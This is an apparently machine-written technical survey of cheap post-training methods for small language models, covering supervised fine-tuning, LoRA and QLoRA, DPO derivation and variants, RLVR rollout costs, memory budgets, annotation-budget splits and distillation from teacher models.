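# Post-training small language models on a limited compute budget: methods and cheap reward signals

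## Post-training, its costs, and what counts as a cheap reward

Post-training is all the training that adapts a language model after its initial training on a large body of text. It turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions or works through mathematics problems. Large laboratories spend heavily on it, but a university group or one person with a rented graphics card (GPU) can also do much of it if the model is small and there is a cheap way to tell good responses from bad ones.

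A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce a response, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different responses, some more likely than others. In reinforcement learning, the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses is called the policy.

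The initial training, or pretraining, adjusts the network's parameters (also called weights) to give a high probability to the token that actually came next in the text. This objective doesn't include answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, and then ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped. The base model already contained the fact, but pretraining had not supplied the form of an answer. Pretraining text also seldom contains the task-specific patterns or the feedback that accurate reasoning requires, as Jiang, Zhang and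 colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*.

In experiments on a limited budget, "small" models have from about 135 million to 8 billion parameters, so even the largest has about a fiftieth as many as the Llama model above. Lambert describes post-training as elicitation, which draws out abilities the base model already has, and thinks this view fits recipes that use little compute better than the compute-heavy ones of the leading laboratories. If so, the choice of base model limits what post-training on a small budget can achieve.

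### Three methods and the data they need

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs demonstrations, which are prompts paired with examples of good responses. The model trains token by token, as in pretraining, but learns to reproduce the example responses. People or a stronger model can write these responses, and Lambert judges that model-written responses have largely replaced human-written ones for this kind of data.

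Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs prepared before training starts. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The loss compares both probabilities with those from a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. This comparison limits how far the trained model moves from its starting point.

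Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs prompts and an automatic way to score responses. The model generates several responses to each prompt, called rollouts, and a program scores them, for instance by comparing the final number with a known answer. Training then makes the higher-scoring rollouts more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch. This repeated sampling is the main practical difference from DPO, which *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) describes as learning from a static dataset without sampling new responses during training.

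In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri gave a Llama model with 1 billion parameters a further round of pretraining on mathematics, code and reasoning text, then applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in sequence, all on one machine with eight GPUs. The SFT stage used about 2.5 billion tokens of demonstrations, and the RLVR stage used about 200,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from about 2% for the base model to 34% after the extra pretraining. It was about 37% after SFT, still 37% after DPO (in a variant meant to be more stable), and between 61% and 72% after RLVR, depending on the algorithm. SFT had a larger effect on IFEval, a test of whether responses obey explicit formatting instructions, where the score tripled from 15% to 46%. The stages therefore seem to improve different abilities, but Siri ran them only in this order,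 so it is unclear how much of the last gain depended on the earlier stages.

### Where the money goes

Post-training requires memory, labels, and the generation and grading of rollouts. It takes little compute compared with pretraining. According to figures cited in *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), SFT of the largest of OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT models took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, while pretraining GPT-3, the underlying model, took 3,640. (A petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second sustained for a day.) Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs, so a compute budget that covers only one run is too small.

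**Memory.** A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 3 GB if each weight is stored as a 16-bit (2-byte) number. Training it takes at least eight times as much memory (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019, *ZeRO*). Training computes a gradient for every weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Adam, the usual optimiser, also keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to set the size of each step. In mixed precision, most of the arithmetic uses fast 16-bit numbers, but the optimiser keeps its averages and a second copy of the weights in 32 bits because small updates would otherwise be lost in rounding.

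| What sits in memory | Bytes per weight | For 1.5 billion weights | Which method needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 3 GB | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 3 GB | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Weights, 32-bit copy | 4 | 6 GB | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 | 6 GB | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 | 6 GB | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| **Subtotal** | **16** | **24 GB** | |
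| Frozen reference model, 16-bit | 2 | 3 GB | DPO; RLVR if it penalises drift |
| Cache for generating rollouts | none | grows with number and length of rollouts | RLVR |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the conventional figure of 16 bytes per parameter, but the actual figure depends on the software. *MegaTrain* (2026) counts a minimum of 12 bytes by leaving out the 32-bit copy of the weights, and *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) counts 20 by also keeping the gradients in 32 bits. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the range is 18 to 30 GB.

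Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses to compute gradients. For a model of this size, with 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens each, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that activations take about 60 GB. Storing only some of them and recomputing the rest reduces this to about 8 GB but requires 33% more computation. The total is still about 32 GB, too much for a 24 GB card, although smaller batches reduce activation memory further.

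LoRA, a popular method, avoids most of this memory use by freezing the weights and training small low-rank matrices added to them. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) calculates the saving for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4.7 billion parameters, with all values stored in 32 bits. Weights, gradients and optimiser states take 69.4 GiB with full training and 18.6 GiB with LoRA, of which 17.4 GiB is the frozen model.

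SFT needs only the basic 16 bytes and the activations. DPO adds the reference model. This copy has no gradients or optimiser states, so its entry in the table is small, but both responses of every pair must pass through both models. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) therefore describes DPO as "SFT-like, but not free". Siri's recipe allowed examples of up to 24,576 tokens, but the extra copy forced a cut to 8,192. This meant discarding the long examples, which changed what the model learned from.

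RLVR needs GPU memory for generation as well as training. During generation, the GPU stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens (the key-value cache) to avoid recomputing them at each step. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) calculates the memory use for Qwen2.5-7B on a single 24 GB card with GRPO, the most common RLVR algorithm. Weights and software overhead leave 5.8 GiB free. The cache for one sequence of 1,536 tokens takes only 84 MiB, so about 71 sequences would fit if the card did nothing but generate. Training on a sequence takes about another 2.2 GiB of working memory, far more than the cache, so only two sequences fit. Small setups often use one GPU for both jobs. vLLM, a widely used generation engine, can run inside the training process and share its memory, though contention between the two is a known risk.

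**Rollouts.** Generation is more of a burden on time than on memory. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide a training step into generation, scoring, the update, and copying the new weights back to the generator. Earlier measurements they cite put generation at roughly 70% to over 90% of the step. In their own measurements, which used shorter responses, it took 49%, rising to 58% when the responses contained longer reasoning. The share is similar in small-scale training. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on four A40 GPUs and found that rollouts took at least half the total time. Beyond a certain batch size, rollout time grew in proportion to the number of rollouts.

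The most extreme figure comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), in which the Allen Institute for AI reports that its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes very long responses, used about 14 times as much compute for generation as for training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) finds that generation also dominates the energy use of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) explains why. A training step processes all the tokens of a known text at once and keeps the processor busy, whereas generation produces one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory for each. Shortening responses, where the task permits it, is therefore among the most direct ways to save compute.

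**Grading.** Grading can take very little time. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with eight rollouts per prompt and rewarded agreement with the most common answer. Computing that reward took 0.40 of the 37.71 seconds in each step, about 1%. A more elaborate reward in the same setup, which also used no second model, took 19.22 seconds and lengthened the step to 59.12 seconds. Grading can delay the whole training loop when the reward requires running code or querying another language model.

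### Signals that cost too much

The remaining cost is labels, and their price depends on who or what judges the responses. For open-ended tasks such as summarising or giving advice, the judges have traditionally been paid human raters. Lambert puts one human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and describes a contract of about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 per human preference pair, and between one and two cents for a pair that one open model writes and another labels. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs, or about 98,000 synthetic ones for the helpfulness task.

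People cannot rate every rollout during training, so the classic method uses a reward model instead. This is a language model trained on human comparisons to output a single score for any response. Collecting those comparisons still costs money, and the reward model needs memory in addition to the policy's. The 16-bit weights of a 7-billion-parameter reward model alone take 14 GB, more than half of a 24 GB card.

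A third option is to prompt a frontier model, one of the strongest commercial systems, to act as a judge. Lambert puts the cost of this feedback at less than $0.01 per item. The total is very small for a fixed set of preference pairs but larger in reinforcement learning, where every rollout needs a score. A run of 400 steps with 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt needs 409,600 scores, which would cost about $4,100 at a cent each.

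Expensive signals can also be wrong. Two of the researchers on *Human or Synthetic?* independently labelled the same 50 comparisons per task, and agreed on 80% of them for helpfulness but only 60% for summarisation. Their automatic judge agreed with each of them on 66% to 78%. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model labels are consistent but biased. Noise matters more on a small budget, which buys few human labels to average over. When Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and DPO, synthetic pairs did at least as well as human ones at every matched budget up to $1,000. Human data overtook them only at $13,000, on one of two tasks and for two of the three models. The exact gap is uncertain because the scores come from a language-model judge, which may favour text written by models. But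 the difference in price is large enough that synthetic pairs are still the practical choice at a few hundred dollars.

### The cheap substitutes

A reward signal is cheap if it needs neither a new human judgement for each response nor a large model to supply the score. Seven kinds recur in work on small models.

| Signal | Where the score comes from | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | A program compares the answer with a reference, or runs unit tests on code | Tasks with checkable results, and the reference answers or tests |
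| Partial credit | The program also gives points to answers that are partly right | A task that splits into parts, or a measure of closeness to the right answer |
| Model size | The response from the larger of two models counts as the chosen one | Two models of different sizes to write the responses |
| Inexpensive judge | A small or low-priced language model scores or compares responses | A prompt with criteria, and a small fee or some GPU time per call |
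| Small reward model | A compact trained model outputs a score | A ready-made model or preference pairs to train one, and memory to hold it |
| Majority vote | The most common answer among several rollouts counts as correct | Several rollouts per prompt, with short answers that a program can compare |
| The model's own confidence | The probabilities that the model gives to its own tokens or answers | Prompts only |

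All of these reward signals sometimes reward a wrong response (a false positive) or fail to reward a correct one (a false negative). A checker's errors come mostly from unusual formats or incomplete tests, which people can find and fix. Errors from majority votes and confidence are harder to fix because these two signals use no information from outside the model. If a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, both signals reward it.

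### How experiments measure accuracy

Most results on small models are accuracy scores on problems with short answers. The usual criterion is exact match, in which a program extracts the final answer from the response, removes formatting differences and checks whether it matches the reference. A model that reaches the right number but writes it in an unexpected place scores zero, so some of the improvement after post-training may come from learning where to put the answer.

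The simplest evaluation protocol generates one answer per problem with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token instead of drawing at random. This takes little compute and is nearly repeatable, but the scores are coarse on small tests. On AIME, a competition whose yearly set of 30 problems is a common benchmark, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

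Avg@k addresses this by randomly sampling k answers to each problem and averaging their accuracy. With k = 32, AIME yields 960 graded answers instead of 30. Lambert reproduces measurements from the development of Olmo 3, in which the standard deviation between repeated evaluations of one model was 0.54 points for AIME 2024 with avg@32 and 1.48 points for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Avg@k differs from pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is right and so gives much higher numbers. Averaging over answers reduces only the noise from sampling one finished model. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can also end at different accuracies, and measuring that variation requires repeating the training.

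## Supervised fine-tuning with a few hundred or a few thousand examples

SFT trains on pairs of a prompt x and an example response y. For each response token, the model computes a probability given the prompt and the response tokens before it. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L(x, y) = −[log π(y<sub>1</sub> | x) + log π(y<sub>2</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>) + … + log π(y<sub>T</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>T−1</sub>)]

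Here π is the policy and T is the number of tokens in the response. If the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the tokens of a three-token response, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.77 per token. Training lowers the loss by making the example response more probable.

The prompt tokens serve as context but add nothing to the loss, because a person or another program supplies the prompt when the model is in use. If a 900-token table preceded a 100-token answer and every token counted, nine tenths of the loss would come from predicting the table. Because only response tokens count, the number of examples is a poor measure of how much training a model gets. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) uses four company datasets whose response tokens per example differ by a factor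 of 18 to 23.

### LoRA and QLoRA

To each frozen weight matrix W, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which are the only parts it trains:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and the number of rows in A, and α is a fixed scaling constant, often 32. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical size in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the matrix's total. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, needs about 268 MB of memory for this matrix at 16 bytes per weight. LoRA needs 33.6 MB for the frozen weights in 16 bits and 2.1 MB for the adapter (the pair B and A) at 16 bytes per weight.

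QLoRA also shrinks the frozen part by rounding its weights to 4 bits each. The 33.6 MB become 8.4 MB, plus some scaling factors. During training, the software converts the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits for each multiplication and passes gradients through them to the adapter, which stays in higher precision. The frozen weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 3.5 GB instead of 14 GB, but the rounding introduces small errors and the conversion adds computation.

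LoRA saves less computation than memory, because the forward pass and most of the backward pass still run through the frozen matrix. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) gives the count for an N × N matrix at rank r as 2N² + 6Nr multiplications per token, compared with 3N² for full fine-tuning. For the matrix above at rank 16, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

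### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, tuning the learning rate (the step size of the updates) for each condition. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples. It fell behind on datasets too large for the adapter to store, and in some settings with large batches. It also did worse with adapters only on the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Rank 256 on those layers did worse than rank 128 on the feed-forward layers, although both had about 0.25 billion trainable parameters.

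A few thousand examples should rarely exceed an adapter's capacity. According to earlier work that Thinking Machines cites, networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. A trained model can encode text at roughly 1 bit per token, so memorising 5,000 responses, each 500 tokens long, would take about 2.5 million bits. A rank-16 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million parameters. This estimate is for storage, and we can infer little from it about how quickly an adapter learns. In tests with 1,000 to 30,000 examples, Baseten (2025), a company that trains and hosts models, found capacity limits at ranks 1 and 4, while most ranks kept pace with full fine-tuning.

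In a broader 2026 study, O'Neill and colleagues, who also work at Baseten, trained nine models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples for one epoch (one pass through the data). Full fine-tuning had a validation loss equal to or lower than LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. LoRA's loss at rank 32 was at most 0.003 nats higher than at rank 64. In a separate test with more epochs, LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning on the tasks themselves.

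Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from learning rates. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33 (0.001 versus 0.00003), but their figure is coarse because the LoRA rates they tried were roughly a factor of three apart. With either ratio, reusing a full fine-tuning rate for LoRA will undertrain the model.

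A learning rate that is too high also lowers accuracy. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which used an encoder (a model that classifies text instead of writing it), full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 84.63% to 82.57% at detecting unsafe prompts, averaged over 15 random seeds each. But the preset LoRA rate was four times the best one, which lowered LoRA's validation accuracy by 3.4 points, more than the gap between the two methods. A poor rate lowered the accuracy of full fine-tuning by only 0.2 points. Similarly, in *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), ten variants of LoRA on Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B all peaked at about the same accuracy when the rate was tuned for each.

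Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, even when their accuracy is equal. At this scale, however, LoRA loses so little accuracy that the choice can be based on memory use.

### Dividing a fixed annotation budget

Someone who can afford 1,000 labels has to decide how to divide them between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs for a later stage such as DPO. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this choice in *Balancing the Budget* with more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. They tested budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% going to SFT and the rest to DPO. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and repeated the comparison on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the same families. All runs used LoRA at rank 32 and two epochs per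 stage.

The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following formatting instructions (scored with IFEval) and grade-school mathematics (scored with GSM8K). For the first two tasks, GPT-4o compared each output with a reference response. GPT-4o also wrote the mathematics demonstrations, and the team kept only those with the correct final answer.

The basic comparison counts examples, so it treats a demonstration and a preference pair as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues then accounted for prices. With GPT-4o at early 2025 rates, a mathematics demonstration cost them $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011, so $10 would buy about 4,300 demonstrations or 9,100 preference labels. For human work, they cite $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They also simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5.

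They leave out training costs because they consider them negligible. At their figures of $1.75 per GPU-hour and 10,000 examples per hour, training costs about $0.0002 per example, not the $0.00001 they give. That is still less than a tenth of the price of a GPT-4o demonstration.

Below about 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT gave the best results. Above that, mixtures with more preference data did increasingly well. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT matched 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. The gain was smallest in mathematics, where the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone. Under most of the simulated prices, the advice was still to buy some demonstrations first and then mainly preference pairs.

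Without any SFT, DPO applied directly to the base model improved the smaller models little or not at all, and it helped only modestly on mathematics even at 8 billion parameters. With 10,000 examples in total, moving 10% of them from DPO to SFT raised results on benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 GSM8K responses from each model. The base model often gave only an answer, even when the instructions asked for numbered steps. DPO penalises movement away from the reference model, here the base model, so it discourages the change in format that the task requires. After training on 10,000 preference pairs without SFT, the model's responses averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data, and one response repeated the same line. With SFT on 1,000 demonstrations first, responses averaged 446 characters and the steps followed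 the requested format.

The threshold of 1,000 examples is less certain than this explanation. With batches of 16, two epochs over 1,000 pairs amount to only 125 updates, and the DPO learning rate was a tenth of the SFT rate. DPO may therefore have looked weak on small data budgets partly because it barely changed the model. The SFT rate was itself only a twentieth of the rate that O'Neill and colleagues later found best for LoRA. The data budget also leaves out the 1,000 demonstrations used to train the Llama model that generated the responses in the mathematics pairs.

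### Does the best split carry over to a larger model?

If the best split for a small model were also the best for a large one, a developer could search on the small model and train the large one only once. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, a September 2026 study, tests this on Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, with the same four kinds of task. The best split did not reliably stay the same across model sizes, especially within the Qwen2.5 family, so the researchers looked for all splits that score within a chosen tolerance of the best one.

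At a tolerance of 10%, these near-optimal ranges covered 55% to 75% of the possible splits on most tasks for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The ranges for small and large models overlapped well, and the pattern also held when GRPO replaced DPO. The resulting recipe is to train the smallest model of a family at the planned budget with five splits, keep the splits that score within 5% to 10% of the best, and use the midpoint of their range for the large model. In runs from 1 to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split scored within 5% of the best on the large model in 94.3% of cases, and within 10% in 97.1%.

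This success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the target covers more than half of all splits. The tolerance is also relative. If the best split scores 60%, a 10% tolerance accepts any score from 54% upwards, and that six-point gap is larger than the gain from many post-training methods. In practice, the exact split matters little as long as some SFT comes first, so an extensive search is seldom worthwhile.

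These findings don't settle what to do with a few hundred examples. The study excludes budgets below 5,000 examples from its scaling analysis because scores there were noisy and sometimes fell as data increased. The 1,000-example threshold of Raghavendra and colleagues falls in that range, so it is best treated as a rough guide. Starting with demonstrations still makes sense on a small budget because they teach the form of an answer directly.

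### Demonstrations written by a stronger model

When the budget is small, most demonstrations come from a teacher, a stronger model that answers the training prompts. A checker or judge removes wrong answers, and the small model (the student) trains on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss. This is a form of distillation. Raghavendra and colleagues compared training on GPT-4o's solutions to GSM8K problems with training on the human-written ones. Accuracy differed slightly but grew with the number of examples in much the same way.

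The quality of the teacher can matter a great deal. In *Efficient Post-Training for Industry-Specialized Reasoning in Small Language Models* (a 2025 workshop paper from Amazon Web Services), Cai, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on FinQA, a set of questions about company financial reports. The two teachers were DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that had been trained on R1's outputs. Each teacher answered the 6,251 training questions ten times, writing out a reasoning trace, the working that precedes the answer. A judge model removed responses with wrong answers.

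| Training data for Qwen3-4B | Examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.05% |
| Reference answers without reasoning | 6,251 | 72.71% |
| Correct R1 traces | 46,647 | 74.98% |
| Shorter half of the correct R1 traces | 23,300 | 73.32% |
| Correct R1 traces, summarised by R1 | 46,647 | 72.62% |
| Correct traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher | 23,678 | 60.16% |

The weak teacher's traces lowered accuracy by almost 11 points, even though all of them ended in correct answers. The fairest comparison is with the shorter R1 traces, a set of nearly the same size, and the difference there is 13 points. Qwen3-4B could already reason before the experiment, so training on poorer reasoning probably replaced better reasoning. Filtering by final answer does not remove such traces. The student trained on all the correct R1 traces also did better than R1 itself, which scored 71.84%.

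The smaller differences in the table are less certain because FinQA has 1,147 test questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points. The full R1 set also had twice as many examples as its shorter half. The best result, 78.64%, came from adding a DPO stage on the student's own responses.

On this evidence, long traces from a strong teacher suit a 4-billion-parameter student, but they may not suit smaller ones. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models of up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long traces or from larger teachers. Mixing long with short traces, or traces from larger and smaller teachers, worked better than either kind alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (November 2026) cites another study in which small students got sharply worse after training on even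 a small amount of long-trace data.

*Ministral 3* (2026), a paper on a family of models from Mistral, reports that ordinary SFT on a mixture of short and long traces left the 3-billion-parameter version brittle and wordy, with much repetition and some responses that never ended. Mistral switched to logit distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, rather than learning only from the token that appears in the text. This reduced the wordiness and made later reinforcement learning more stable, but it requires the teacher's probabilities, which a text-only service does not provide.

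Size may not be the only reason for the different results, because Qwen3-4B had already learned to write long traces before Cai and colleagues trained it. Short correct solutions are the safer starting point for a student that has 3 billion parameters or fewer, or that hasn't already been trained to write long traces. Long traces should take up much of the budget only after training on them has improved results on held-out problems.

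### Forgetting

SFT changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and the loss does not reward it for keeping those abilities. O'Neill and colleagues measured the damage by training models on one company task and testing them on the others and on IFEval. Training raised the score on its own task by 0.32 to 0.66 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for three of the four tasks, and lowered the score on every other task by 0.05 to 0.44. The team had refined the training examples until they passed the same judge that later scored the models, which may inflate the gains but does not affect the IFEval scores.

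More passes over the same data made the forgetting worse. When Qwen3-8B was fully fine-tuned on customer support examples, its IFEval score was 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Scores fell by similar amounts with LoRA. Validation loss stopped improving after about two epochs. Replacing repeated passes with an equal number of new examples, such as a second pass over 5,000 examples with 5,000 new ones, lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Collecting more demonstrations is therefore a better use of a limited budget than training for more epochs.

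Weight interpolation is a cheap way to try to undo some forgetting. It averages the weights from before and after SFT:

θ<sub>λ</sub> = (1 − λ)θ<sub>base</sub> + λθ<sub>SFT</sub>

An interpolation weight λ of 0 gives the old model, and a λ of 1 gives the fully fine-tuned one. With LoRA, interpolating means multiplying the adapter's contribution by λ. Trying different values of λ requires no further training, only an evaluation of each resulting model.

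In *L20-Edu-135M*, Li (2026) built a model of 134.5 million parameters from scratch on a single GPU. Li then fine-tuned it on general instruction data and measured its average accuracy on six standard tests of knowledge and common sense.

| λ (share of SFT weights) | Six-task mean |
|---|---|
| 0 (before SFT) | 0.41407 |
| 0.25 | 0.41384 |
| 0.5 | 0.41465 |
| 0.75 | 0.41332 |
| 0.875 | 0.41497 |
| 1 (full SFT) | 0.41374 |

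Li released the version with λ = 0.875, which later served as the starting point for a failed attempt at reinforcement learning. Li considers its gain of 0.0009 over the old model too small to show a general benefit. Each training stage ran only once, so the variation in scores between random seeds is unknown. Li also chose the best of six candidates on the same tests that supply the reported score, which favours candidates that scored well by chance.

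The sizes of the tests also suggest that the differences are noise. ARC-Challenge, one of the six, has 1,172 questions, and about six more correct answers there would produce the whole gain. About two fewer would account for the drop after full SFT, so the experiment hardly shows forgetting. The scores also go up and down as λ increases, with the worst and the best at neighboring values, as one would expect from noise. Li did not measure how well the candidates follow instructions, so we don't know how much of that ability is lost by mixing the old weights back in.

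## Direct preference optimisation on models of 124 million to 1 billion parameters

Unlike SFT, DPO trains a model on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning with a reward model.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Suppose that a reward function r(x, y) scores every response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for leaving the reference model π<sub>ref</sub>:

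maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the price of that movement. The problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the resulting probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives two responses 50% each and their rewards are 1 and 0, the best policy gives the better one 73% at β = 1 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1.

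Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last step needs a model of how raters choose. Rafailov and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the chosen response y<sub>c</sub> to the rejected response y<sub>r</sub> is σ(r(x, y<sub>c</sub>) − r(x, y<sub>r</sub>)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). Both responses have the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the policy in training in place of π\* and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

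L = −log σ(β[log(π(y<sub>c</sub> | x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>c</sub> | x)) − log(π(y<sub>r</sub> | x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>r</sub> | x))])

Suppose β is 0.1 and a pair has log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is about seven times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss is 0.474. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693.

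The gradient raises log π(y<sub>c</sub>) and lowers log π(y<sub>r</sub>), with a weight of βσ(−margin). For this pair, σ(−margin) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.378, so training gradually shifts towards pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

The reference model never changes, so software can compute its log-probabilities once, store two numbers per pair and remove the model from memory. DPO then needs no more memory for weights than SFT. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, reports nearly identical training losses with precomputed log-probabilities, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses them. In a comparison for *Tulu 3*, DPO took about 4 hours on one machine. Reinforcement learning against a reward model took 28 hours on two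 machines, about 14 times as much machine time, and scored slightly lower.

### Length normalisation and other variants

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so long responses can move the margin more than short ones. Human and model judges also tend to favour long responses. Together, these effects can teach a model to be wordy. The length-normalised variant divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

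L = −log σ((β/|y<sub>c</sub>|) log(π(y<sub>c</sub> | x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>c</sub> | x)) − (β/|y<sub>r</sub>|) log(π(y<sub>r</sub> | x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>r</sub> | x)))

If the chosen response above has 100 tokens and the rejected one 50, the difference is 2/100 + 3/50 = 0.08. With β = 5, the margin is 0.4 and the loss is 0.513. Values of β are not interchangeable between the two versions. For a pair of 50-token responses, β = 5 here is equivalent to β = 0.1 in the standard loss.

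In tests for *Tulu 3*, the SFT model averaged 55.7 across benchmarks, standard DPO 55.2 and the best length-normalised DPO run 57.3. But *Tulu 3* tried only one setting of the standard loss and six of the length-normalised loss, which scored from 46.8 to 57.3, so the settings affected the score more than the choice of loss did. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) uses the length-normalised loss on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, after a search over β and the learning rate.

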